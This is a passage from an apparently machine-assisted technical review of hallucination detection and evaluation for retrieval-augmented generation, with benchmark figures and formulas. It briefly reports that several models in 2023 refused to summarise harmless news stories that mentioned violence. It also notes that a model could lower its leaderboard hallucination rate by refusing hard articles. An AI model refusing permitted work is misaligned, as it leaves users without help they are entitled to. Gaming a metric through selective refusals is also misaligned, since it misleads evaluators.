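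*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also reports transfer above chance, for a detector trained on trivia questions and tested on reading comprehension. AUROC averaged about 0.72 over three models and reached 0.85 for one. Both tasks are forms of question answering, so the result provides little evidence about summaries.

### Reliance on the source in both tasks

A signal that directly reflects the model's use of the source should be less tied to one task. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in a part of the hidden state that barely affects the choice of the next word directly. They gave Qwen3-8B passages containing a planted falsehood, such as that Gyanendra of Nepal played Crocodile Dundee. Normally, the model preferred the passage's answer to the one in its memory for 88% of the questions in one dataset. When the researchers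 scrambled this part of the hidden state in four layers, the figure fell to 22%. Accuracy on questions the model had to answer from memory fell by at most two percentage points.

Kuleshova and colleagues' detector, DarkLens, measures how large this part is and how strongly the model's stored knowledge changes its predictions, then combines the two measures. For the three models tested on both tasks, AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77 on questions and 0.58 to 0.66 on CNN/DailyMail summaries. For six models on XSum summaries, it was 0.65 to 0.71. The signal is present in both tasks but weaker in summaries. They chose the layer and other settings separately for each dataset, using labelled examples, so the experiment does not show that a detector tuned on one task would work on the other.

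*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in a broader comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets. For detectors that need training, it fitted a separate version on each dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA averaged 0.81 on question answering and scored 0.67 on XSum. So when a detector trained on answers does badly on summaries, some of the shortfall may have nothing to do with transfer.

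### Why detectors fail to transfer

Length is the simplest shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that length alone often identifies them as well as more sophisticated detectors do. Rathmayr and colleagues ranked RAGTruth's responses purely by length. This gave an AUROC of 0.71 on answers but 0.52 on summaries, so a detector trained on the answers to flag long responses would gain almost nothing from length on the summaries. Their own detector made little use of length, since its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when they compared responses of similar length.

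The share of hallucinated examples also differs between tasks. This lets detectors score well by recognising the task, as in the JSON case. It also makes a flagging threshold set on one task less suitable for another. At the default threshold, the detector by Rathmayr and colleagues had an F1 of 0.76 on all responses but only 0.40 on those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, of which about 10% were hallucinated. AUROC for these two models was still above 0.8. F1 fell partly because hallucinations are rare in their responses. A new threshold, set on labelled examples from the new task, can recover only some of the lost performance.

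A word missing from the article is a fair sign of hallucination in CNN/DailyMail summaries, which copy heavily, but less so in XSum, where even faithful sentences use new words. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained detectors on one of these datasets and tested them on the other. Detectors based on surface cues such as shared words lost much of their accuracy, while a linear classifier on hidden states transferred. Answers also vary in how much they copy, from a name lifted out of a passage to an explanation in the model's own words. Source length also matters. The text-based detectors in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* scored 0.87 on HaluEval's answers but at most 0.57 on its summaries, partly because they cut off long articles. Checking the article in pieces raised the summary score by about 0.12.

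The hardest problem to fix is that the hallucination label means different things in different datasets. Annotators of RAGTruth marked content that the source does not support. For SQuAD, Dubanowska and colleagues had a language model check whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. A correct answer that a model gives from memory can therefore count as a hallucination under RAGTruth's definition but not under the one used for SQuAD. Some of the failure on SQuAD may come from this change in labels rather than from the detectors.

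Rathmayr and colleagues trained detectors on up to 428,619 answers marked correct or incorrect without any source, and tested them on RAGTruth. Their AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.72, against 0.88 to 0.89 for detectors trained on only 15,090 responses labelled for whether the source supported them. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, but the difference was still 0.08 to 0.21 in a closer comparison.

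### A test of real transfer

A convincing test would train a detector on one task, such as summarisation, and choose its layer, settings and threshold on that task too. The evaluator would then run it unchanged on a different task, with new documents and labels that use the same definition of support. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing any detector with naive classifiers. The two most important here are one given only the task and one given only the response's length.

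The task-only classifier matters when an evaluator pools several tasks. Within a single task it scores exactly 0.5, so reporting each task separately removes that shortcut. The length-only classifier has to learn on the training task whether longer outputs are worse, like the detector it is compared with. The evaluator also needs a detector trained on the new task, to show what score was achievable. The result can then be expressed as:

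*advantage kept* = (transferred score − baseline) ÷ (same-task score − baseline)

Lookback Lens kept 91% of its advantage over chance (0.5) on marked passages when it moved from answers to summaries, and 78% in the other direction. On eight-token windows, it kept 46% and 43%, respectively. Chuang and colleagues did not report results for a classifier that uses only length. If such a classifier scored above 0.5, using it as the baseline instead of chance would lower all four percentages.

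None of the studies above ran this full test between summaries and answers. Until someone does, a company that reuses a summary detector needs labelled answers from its own system to set the threshold and to check that the detector does better than length alone.

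## Where a retrieval-augmented system summarises, and where it does something else

Vectara's second reason for testing models on summaries was that the model in a RAG system acts as a summariser. But only one of a RAG system's several steps resembles summarising, and how well that step works also depends on the text that the earlier steps supply.

### One question from query to citation

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, give the example of a user who asks how to prepare for an ultrasound. A typical system would deal with the question in six steps:

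1. Query: the system turns the question into a search query, sometimes after rewording it.
2. Search: the retriever finds passages that seem to match.
3. Ranking: a slower and more accurate model may reorder the matches, and the system keeps the best few.
4. Assembly: the system puts those passages into a prompt, together with the question and an instruction to use nothing else.
5. Answer: the reader writes a reply from the prompt.
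6. Citation: the reader or a separate program attaches a passage to each statement as its source.

The fifth step looks like summarising. According to the first retrieved passage in the example, a 3D ultrasound in pregnancy works best between 20 and 32 weeks, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. One model's answer recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", merging the two statements into one that the source contradicts. Another model made a similar error when it summarised the article about Zac Goldsmith and called Sadiq Khan a former mayor.

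The same passage also shows a problem that a summariser doesn't have. The passage is about when to have an ultrasound, but the user asked how to prepare for one. Even a perfect summary of it could be no use to this user.

### The case for the analogy

Vectara describes the reader in a RAG system as a model that summarises the retrieved text "to concisely answer the user's original question". On this view, a summary answers the broad question of what a text says, and a RAG answer is a summary that keeps only the parts relevant to a narrower question. Vectara built its test on the same idea. The prompt tells the model that it is a chatbot answering questions from data and must stick to the passage, and the "question" is a request for a concise summary.

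The argument works well for questions like the ultrasound one, where the answer is a paragraph drawn from a few passages. The reader model gets the same kind of instruction as a summariser and can make the same two kinds of error, misrepresenting the source or adding to it. If the two tasks are alike, a model should also produce unsupported content about equally often in both.

### RAGTruth's comparison of three tasks

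RAGTruth is the closest comparison because Niu and colleagues applied one labelling scheme to three tasks. Six models summarised 943 news articles, answered 989 everyday questions from three retrieved passages each, and described 1,033 businesses from structured data and customer reviews. Two annotators marked the unsupported words in every response. They agreed on whether there were any in 91.8% of responses, and a third review settled substantial disagreements. They counted true statements that were not in the source as hallucinations, but gave them an extra label so that other researchers could choose not to count them.

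The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one hallucination, calculated for each model from the published counts.

| Model | Summaries | Answers | Business descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.7 | 7.6 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.5 | 32.4 | 83.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.3 | 40.3 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.0 | 51.6 | 86.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.4 | 38.2 | 92.7 |
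| All six | 29.8 | 29.1 | 68.6 |

The totals for summaries and answers are less than a point apart, but this is partly by chance, so they support the analogy less strongly than they seem to. Mistral 7B did far worse on summaries than on answers, while all three Llama models did somewhat worse on answers. Without Mistral, the totals would be about 23% for summaries and 27% for answers. The two tasks are also alike in that hallucinations were more likely towards the end of the response.

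The average number of hallucinations per summary rose from 0.29 for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest third, but the average per answer stayed at about 0.5 whatever the length of the passages. Niu and colleagues suggest that the passages are more structured, so extra length adds little difficulty.

The analogy with summarisation fails for the business descriptions, which models wrote from JSON, a format that lists named fields and their values. Models often mishandled times and attributes. Some of the errors depend on a labelling decision. When a field was empty, some models wrote that the business lacked the feature, and annotators counted this as a hallucination because the data used "False" or "No" for real absences. Even so, a company whose system reads product tables or customer records can learn little about that system from a hallucination rate measured on news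 summaries.

The six models date from 2023. Tamber and colleagues ran twelve models, most of them newer, on RAGTruth's three tasks and checked the outputs with FaithJudge. Pooling their counts gives hallucination rates of 10.0% for summaries, 6.1% for answers and 18.7% for business descriptions. They kept only sources on which at least one of the original six models had hallucinated, so the rates would probably be lower on an unselected set. FaithJudge's own errors also matter at rates this low. Still, these models seem no worse at answering from passages than at summarising, and perhaps slightly better.

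All of these figures measure whether the passages support the response. They leave open whether the passages contained what the user needed to know.

### Passages that lack the answer

FaithEval, a test that Ming and colleagues published in 2024, includes 2,400 questions whose answers are not in the supplied text. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, gives an example. The text has figures for people who drove alone in 2009, but its figures for carpooling are from 2015. The question is which group was larger in 2009, and the correct response is "unknown". The difficulty arises only when someone asks a question, because a summariser could report both figures with their years.

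In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate a reader's mistakes from gaps in the retrieved text. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible and definite answer. If the question is what country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so a system can apply it while running, without knowing the correct answer.

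They had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort questions into sufficient and insufficient cases, after it had matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then ran several models on three sets of questions. One set, Musique, has questions that require combining two to four facts. The dataset supplies the passages and classes these questions as answerable, but 55.4% of cases were insufficient.

When the passages were insufficient to answer a question, models often answered wrongly instead of declining. Supplying passages also made them less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. Some of the drop is expected, because retrieval let the models answer questions they had been right to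 decline without it.

Declining whenever the passages are insufficient would be safe, but it would lose many correct answers. The leading models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly with insufficient passages. In some cases the model had learned the answer in training, in others the passages supplied a missing link, and some yes-or-no questions allowed a lucky guess. Many of these answers are true but unfaithful to the passages. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's estimate of its own confidence to decide when to decline. Among the questions the models did answer, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 2–10%.

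These results compare different questions, and the ones with insufficient passages may also be harder. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) removed that problem by asking each question twice, once with a text that contains the answer and once with a near-copy that lacks a key fact. Its benchmark, PFaithBench, has 3,344 such pairs. The prompt told models to use only the text and to reply "I don't know" if it was not enough. The figures below are percentages, averaged over the benchmark's four parts.

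| Model | Answers although the text is insufficient | Declines although the text is sufficient | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |

"Right both times" means that the model answered correctly with the full text and declined to answer with the altered one. Qwen3.5-9B scored highest of the 39 models, at 64.4%. By the published averages, 34 of the 39 answered when the evidence was missing more often than they declined when it was present, though the paper's text gives 35. Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably reduce unsupported answers. It doubled their rate for Qwen3.6-27B but nearly halved it for Qwen3.5-9B.

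Training can improve the balance, but only with the right examples. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on multi-fact questions that always came with sufficient text and single-fact questions that never did. The model apparently learned to go by the type of question. It declined 62% of single-fact questions when the text contained the answer, and answered 63% of multi-fact questions when it did not. Detectors that recognised JSON took the same kind of shortcut. Training on each question both with and without sufficient text raised the share of multi-fact questions that the model handled correctly in both cases from 30% to 61%.

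An ordinary summarisation test gives a model no credit for declining, because declining to summarise an ordinary article is always a mistake. Vectara reports an "answer rate" alongside its hallucination rates, and explains that models sometimes wrongly conclude that they lack the information to reply. In a RAG system, declining is sometimes the only correct response, so a model that never declines can look good on a summarisation test and still be dangerous in a RAG system.

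### Passages that contradict what the model learned

A passage can also contain a wrong answer. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) took 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They changed the answer in the document by different amounts and compared each model's replies with and without the document. The table shows how often four of the six models gave the document's answer, depending on whether the document or the model's memory was right.

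| Model | Only the document was right | Only the model's memory was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 52.9% |

Wu and colleagues wanted true answers, so the percentages in the last column are failure rates. GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with a false one in about six cases out of ten. Models were less likely to adopt the altered answer when it was far from the original. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for treating agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The original document gives 30 mg, and GPT-4o's answer from memory was 20 mg. GPT-4o answered 45 mg when the altered document gave 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the altered document gave 300 mg.

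FaithEval applies the opposite rule to ClashEval. According to *aiXamine* (2025), which includes FaithEval in a broader set of safety tests, a faithful model should follow a passage even when the passage contradicts common sense. A model that gives up its own correct answer to follow the passage therefore passes FaithEval but fails ClashEval. Summarisation tests apply the same rule as FaithEval, because a faithful summary repeats what is in the document.

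The two tests also seem to give conflicting results. Using ClashEval, Wu and colleagues found that models adopt false passages too readily, while Bang and colleagues, summarising FaithEval's results, report that models often fall back on common knowledge instead of following the text. The difference may come from how implausible the false statements are. ClashEval's changes range from slight to absurd, and models resist the absurd ones, while FaithEval deliberately uses statements that contradict common knowledge.

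Newer models still struggle to follow passages that contradict real-world facts. Two parts of PFaithBench use the same questions, one with the original passages and one with passages altered to contradict those facts. In both, the correct answer is whatever the passage states. Gemma-4-31B was right 85.5% of the time with the original passages and 42.1% with the altered ones. It declined to answer slightly more often with the altered passages (13.3% against 8.9%), but answers that did not match the passage rose much more, from 5.7% to 44.6%. Some of these were probably true answers from memory.

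Conflicts between a document and what the model learned in training are probably less common in news summarisation than in work with company documents. A news article about a recent event usually agrees with what the model learned or concerns something it never saw, so the model has little reason to depart from the text. An internal company policy may contradict an older version that the model saw in training, and then the user needs the document's answer. If the retrieved page is a satirical article, the user needs the model to ignore it. A good summarisation score is some evidence that a model can follow a document that contradicts its training, but no evidence that it can tell when to ignore one.

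### Several passages at once

RAG systems usually give the language model more than one passage, and the passages can overlap, differ in relevance or disagree. Most summarisation tests supply a single document.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to the reader's in *From Single to Multi*. They gave each of five models two to ten documents and asked for a bulleted summary of their content on one subtopic. The documents were news articles or conversations, with labels for the facts relevant to each subtopic. The average error rate, the share of a summary's points that matched none of the labelled facts, ranged from about 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations.

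Belem and colleagues call these points hallucinated, but a point could count as hallucinated even if the documents fully supported it. When they checked more than 700 points by hand, most of the errors were points that were redundant, off the subtopic or too general to be useful. The figures are therefore not comparable with RAGTruth's, but these errors still matter to a user who asked a particular question.

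Between two and ten documents, the error rate varied by only about 5 points at most for most models and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the models left out more of the relevant facts as the number of documents grew. Asking only for facts that appeared in more than one document made summaries shorter but raised the average error rate by about 10 points for news and 4 for conversations, which suggests that comparing documents is harder than condensing them.

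Belem and colleagues also asked for summaries of a subtopic that none of the documents discussed, with instructions to reply "No insights found" if there was nothing to summarise. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Insufficient passages are therefore a problem for summarisers too when the request names a topic that the documents may not cover. Summarisation tests could easily include such requests, which would make them a better guide to RAG.

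The documents in that study never contradicted each other. FaithEval includes 1,500 questions with documents that do, for example by giving different names for the same character. The model should report the conflict instead of choosing one answer. Bang and colleagues report that this is hard for models, especially when the contradiction is subtle.

Extra documents can also protect against a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each ClashEval question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less likely to adopt the answer in the altered document. But overall accuracy fell, and the models more often gave an answer that came from neither that document nor their memory.

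### Irrelevant passages

Search often returns passages that share words with the question but have nothing to do with its answer. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) examines questions that models answered correctly on their own but wrongly with retrieval. For Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passages in 77% of these cases when the passages came from low in the search ranking, and in 37% when they were random.

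Passages that nearly match seem to mislead a model mostly by offering a plausible wrong name, while random passages can lead it to a wrong answer that they don't contain. Errors of the first kind are also difficult for a checker to catch, because the wrong name does appear in the source and a test based on shared words would pass it.

The more recent PFaithBench made the text insufficient for its multi-fact questions by replacing one necessary fact with an irrelevant one. Gemma-4-31B still answered 38.8% of these questions, compared with 20.0% of single-fact questions, where the missing fact had been deleted or made vague. For Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning on, the figures were 79.1% and 54.5%. The two sets differ in their questions as well as their edits, so the irrelevant fact may not explain the whole gap. Models may also be more likely to guess a missing fact when the text gives the other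 necessary fact.

### Citations to the wrong passage

A summary of one document needs no citations, since every sentence has the same source. In a RAG answer, a sentence can be true and supported by one retrieved passage but cite another. A user who checks the citation won't find the claim there and may reject a correct answer. Other users may trust the citation without checking it.

Checking this requires two tests for each claim *c*. The first is whether any retrieved passage supports *c*, and the second is whether the cited passage does. The difference gives the rate of misplaced citations:

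*misplaced citations* = share of claims that some retrieved passage supports − share that the cited passage supports

Vectara noticed in 2023 that models sometimes attributed statements to the wrong source, and planned a separate leaderboard for citation accuracy, which a summarisation score doesn't measure. Worledge and colleagues' figure for GPT-4 answers with citations added afterwards doesn't isolate wrong attributions either, because it also counts claims that no available passage supported.

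### Separating the sources of error

*Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) sorts a RAG system's mistakes into four groups: poor or outdated retrieval, faulty reasoning, unfaithful answers, and problems with the evaluation or refusals to answer. In one case of faulty reasoning, the system found the right documents about two mountains but never compared their heights. Such a list helps to diagnose single failures. To see how much a summarisation test can reveal about the total, it is enough to split questions by whether their passages suffice:

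*wrong answers* = *s* × *u*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *u*₀

Here *s* is the share of questions with sufficient passages, *u*₁ is the rate of wrong answers to those questions, and *u*₀ is the rate for the rest. Refusals don't count as wrong answers.

As an invented example, suppose that 80% of questions have sufficient passages, and that the reader answers 5% of those (*u*₁) and 40% of the others (*u*₀) wrongly. The total error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%. Two thirds of the wrong answers come from questions without sufficient passages, which an ordinary summarisation test never includes. Halving *u*₁ would lower the total to 10%, and halving *u*₀ would lower it to 8%. If retrieval were as poor as in Musique, where only 44.6% of questions had sufficient passages, the total would be about 24% at the original error rates.

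PFaithBench's single-fact questions allow a more realistic example. The table below keeps *s* at 80% and sets *u*₀ to the share of questions that the model answered even though the text was insufficient. Some of those answers were correct from memory, so the totals are rates of wrong or unsupported answers.

| | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with sufficient text (*u*₁) | 3.4% | 3.9% |
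| Answers with insufficient text (in place of *u*₀) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| Total if 80% of texts suffice | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| Part of the total due to insufficient text | 59% | 78% |

These two models would seem almost equally good if tested only with sufficient passages, but in a system where one search in five fails, the second would make twice as many errors. The real difference could be smaller, because PFaithBench's insufficient texts are near-copies of sufficient ones, and a model may be more likely to decline when a search returns something obviously unrelated.

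The term *u*₁ also includes errors that don't come from misreading. A passage counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition even if its answer is false, and a reader that repeats that answer faithfully will be wrong. If 3% of sufficient passages give a false answer and the reader always follows them, *u*₁ is 3% even if the reader misreads nothing. Summarisation leaderboards measure misreadings and additions, so they miss this part of *u*₁ and all of *u*₀.

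### What the usual RAG metrics cover

Developers often evaluate RAG systems with three automatic scores, which the RAGAS toolkit helped to popularise. Wu and colleagues list them as faithfulness, context relevance and answer relevance, each judged by a language model. For faithfulness, RAGAS splits the answer into claims and checks each one against the retrieved passages.

| Score | What it measures | Part of the formula | What it can miss |
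|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the passages support the answer's claims | Misreadings and additions in *u*₁, and unsupported answers in *u*₀ | False passages |
| Context relevance | Whether the retrieved text bears on the question | *s*, roughly | Passages on the right topic that lack the answer |
| Answer relevance | Whether the reply addresses the question | Replies that are off the point | False replies that are on the point |

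Faithfulness covers both error terms only if the test includes questions that the retrieved passages are insufficient to answer. Measured on summaries, it covers only the first term. Correct answers from memory also lower the faithfulness score, although the formula does not count them as wrong.

Context relevance is a poor substitute for sufficiency. The text about driving and carpooling is highly relevant to the question of which group was larger in 2009, but it doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Answer relevance can even penalise a system for saying "I don't know", which hardly addresses the question but may be the best available reply. A developer who wants to estimate *s* therefore needs a separate sufficiency check, such as the one Joren and colleagues ran with Gemini.

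Some checkers can't detect these problems because they don't see the user's question. HalluGuard (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025), a detector with 4 billion parameters, takes only a document and a claim. It matched the larger MiniCheck on RAGTruth, with a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. But if someone asks how to prepare for an ultrasound and the system replies that the baby's sex is visible from 17 weeks, HalluGuard would probably accept the reply because the document supports it.

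False passages are the hardest case, because all three scores compare the question, the passages and the answer only with one another. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a detector that judges "factual accuracy" by whether the retrieved passages support the answer. That is reasonable for a collection that someone keeps correct and up to date, but not for the open web, where an answer of 45 mg to the olanzapine question would pass if the retrieved page gave that dose. An evaluator has to compare the answer with a source outside the system to catch such an error.

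## Summarisation leaderboards as a measure of retrieval-augmented generation

A developer choosing a model for a RAG system could run all of these checks on every candidate, but looking up a published ranking is much less work. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* reports that many organisations use the company's leaderboard for this purpose. The leaderboard gives each model one number, the share of its summaries that a detector flags as hallucinated. That number also depends on which articles the model summarised, the prompt, how Vectara treated refusals, and which detector it used.

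### From prompt to score

For the first version, in November 2023, Vectara gave twelve models about 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. It asked each model to summarise each document and stick to the text, then checked the summaries with HHEM. Some models refused to summarise harmless news stories because the stories mentioned violence or a pornographic website, so Vectara calculated hallucination rates from the 831 documents that every model had summarised.

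GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.0%, and PaLM-Chat had the highest, at 27.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 3.5%, Llama 2 70B 5.1% and Claude 2 8.5%. On 831 documents, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo is about four summaries, so the test separated good models from bad ones better than it ranked the good ones.

This problem grew as models improved. By August 2025, Vectara listed 25 models with hallucination rates below 2%. The best, Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B, had a rate of 0.6%, and a gap of 0.1 percentage points between two models meant a difference of about one hallucinated summary. Vectara acknowledged that the top models' rates had become close together and replaced the test articles later that year.

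### The harder version of late 2025

The new dataset has over 7,700 articles from ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara classes about half of them as high-complexity, such as a chip manual that explains how the voltage on certain pins sets the order in which a device tries its start-up modes. Articles can be up to 32,000 tokens long. Tamber and colleagues report that the median article in the old dataset had about 217 words and that a quarter had 42 or fewer.

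Vectara also rewrote the prompt, which now tells the model to use only the passage, infer nothing, keep the tone, and limit the summary to 20% of the original length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model may reply with a fixed sentence declining the task. The length limit is strict for short texts. A summary of a 217-word article can be at most 43 words, while GPT-4's summaries on the old dataset averaged 81.

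The new prompt no longer presents the task as a chatbot answering a question, so the test now looks less like RAG.

| Model | Old articles, August 2025 | New articles, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% (best at launch) |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% at high reasoning effort, 4.9% at minimal | Above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | Above 10% |
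| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not listed | Above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not listed | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was only about 44th on the old articles. Vectara attributes the generally higher rates to the harder dataset, and its results fit this explanation because rates were consistently higher for complex articles and tended to rise with length. But the prompt changed at the same time as the articles, and the launch results do not separate the two effects.

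The rates in the last column date from the launch. Vectara has since added more models, and as of the 11 May 2026 update the leaderboard covered more than 100 and used HHEM-2.3 as the judge.

### Why reasoning models scored badly

Most of the models with rates above 10% in the table are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their final answer. Reasoning may make summaries less faithful. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) tested this on 28 models. The reasoning models captured more of the important content and included less padding, but they were no more faithful than similar models without reasoning, and sometimes less. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 93.9% for faithfulness and the ordinary version 95.3%, a difference of 1.4 percentage points, which could explain only a small part of a rate above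 10%.

*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on eight datasets with a plain prompt and four prompts that asked for some form of reasoning. The model's average AlignScore fell from 72.2 with the plain prompt to between 60.0 and 67.3 with the reasoning prompts. For two of the reasoning prompts, however, most of the fall came from CNN/DailyMail, where the score dropped from 83.5 to 6.4 and 11.9. Averaged over the other seven datasets, both scored within three points of the plain prompt. The drop on CNN/DailyMail may have more to do with the format of the summaries than with their faithfulness.

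Vectara's own results on the old articles allow a closer comparison, because it ran several models with different amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal, high) | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini (low, high) | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (off, on) | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental versions | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, original versions | 3.9% | 14.3% |
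| DeepSeek V3 and R1, 2025 updates | 8.0% | 7.7% |

Reasoning has no consistent effect on the leaderboard results. It was associated with far fewer flagged summaries for GPT-5 and far more for the original DeepSeek-R1, though the DeepSeek difference disappeared in the updated versions. The old articles were short, so reasoning could still make summaries of long or technical articles worse. Testing this would require repeating the same comparisons on the new articles.

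Vectara's leaderboard scores only the final summary, so it misses errors in a model's reasoning that do not reach the output. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) studied small reasoning models answering questions from a supplied text and found that they were often unfaithful to the text, more so in their intermediate steps than in their answers.

Another possible explanation is that the leaderboard counts valid inferences as additions. According to the chip manual, if the first start-up mode fails, the device tries the second, third and fourth. A model might write that the device has three fallback modes, which follows from the text but does not appear in it. This is faithful under the rule Maynez and colleagues used, but it arguably breaks the instruction not to infer, and a detector might flag it. If reasoning models make more such inferences, their hallucination rates will overstate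 how often they mislead readers.

None of these studies tested that explanation. A test would need people to read the flagged summaries and separate valid inferences from errors. An outside researcher can't do this for the new leaderboard, because Vectara keeps the articles private.

### Refusals and summary length

The new leaderboard leaves refusals out of the rate:

*hallucination rate* = flagged summaries ÷ summaries the model wrote

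A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles, as Vectara points out. For example, a model that hallucinates on 5% of 900 ordinary articles and half of 100 hard ones has a rate of 95 in 1,000, or 9.5%, if it summarises everything. If it refuses all the hard articles, its rate falls to 45 in 900, or 5%.

Vectara publishes the answer rate next to the hallucination rate, and its list of the top 25 models at launch included only those that answered at least 95% of the time. This limits how much a model can gain by refusing, but the model in the example could still refuse to summarise 50 of the hard articles, stay on the list, and reduce its rate to 7.4%.

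The 2023 method avoided this problem by comparing models only on documents that all of them had summarised, but this meant discarding the summaries of every other document. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo tied on the shared documents, but GPT-4 Turbo was about 0.3 points worse when Vectara compared them on all the documents.

Summary length matters because a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. In 2023, PaLM-Chat's summaries averaged 221 words and PaLM's only 36. If errors were independent and equally likely at every word, their hallucination rates of 27.2% and 12.1% would correspond to one error in about 700 words for PaLM-Chat and one in about 280 for PaLM, so PaLM-Chat would make fewer errors per word. That assumption understates PaLM-Chat's errors per word, because its errors came in clusters, as in the Veeru Devgan summary. Still, much of the gap in hallucination rates may be due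 to length.

Length explains less of the difference between newer models. On the old articles, Claude Sonnet 4's summaries averaged 116 words and the detector flagged 4.5% of them, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 65 words and it flagged 0.7%. Claude's summaries were 1.8 times as long, but the detector flagged them more than six times as often. The new 20% limit rules out the longest summaries, but models that write much less than the limit still have an advantage.

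### Errors near the end of long summaries

Long summaries tend to become less faithful to the source towards the end. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked four fairly small models to summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split the summaries into atomic facts, used an entailment model to score how well the document supported each one, from 0 to 1, and compared the average score in each fifth of the summary. With Wikipedia articles of 6,000 tokens, the score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.74 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B was the exception, rising from 0.82 to 0.86.

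The decline was steeper in longer summaries, but in short summaries it was about the same whether the document had 1,000 tokens or 8,000. Vectara found higher hallucination rates for longer articles, but its prompt also allows longer summaries for them, so part of the increase may come from the length of the summaries.

Summaries written by people did not get worse towards the end, so the decline is not inherent to summarising. Yang and colleagues suggest that models gradually shift their attention from the document to their own text. Llama put nearly four times as much attention on the final sentence of its summary as on the first or middle one, whereas Mistral's attention was about equal across all three. The evidence is only a correlation in a small number of models. Summarising the document in sections and merging the results raised Llama's score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75.

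A RAG system that writes long reports from retrieved documents would probably hallucinate more than its model's rate on short summaries suggests, while one that answers in two sentences would largely avoid this problem.

### One detector and a hidden test set

Changing the detector can change the results even if the summaries stay the same. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* announced a new detector and a leaderboard based on it. Each model below has the same average summary length and answer rate in the 2023 and 2025 tables, so Vectara almost certainly rescored the old summaries.

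| Model | First HHEM, November 2023 | HHEM-2.1, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

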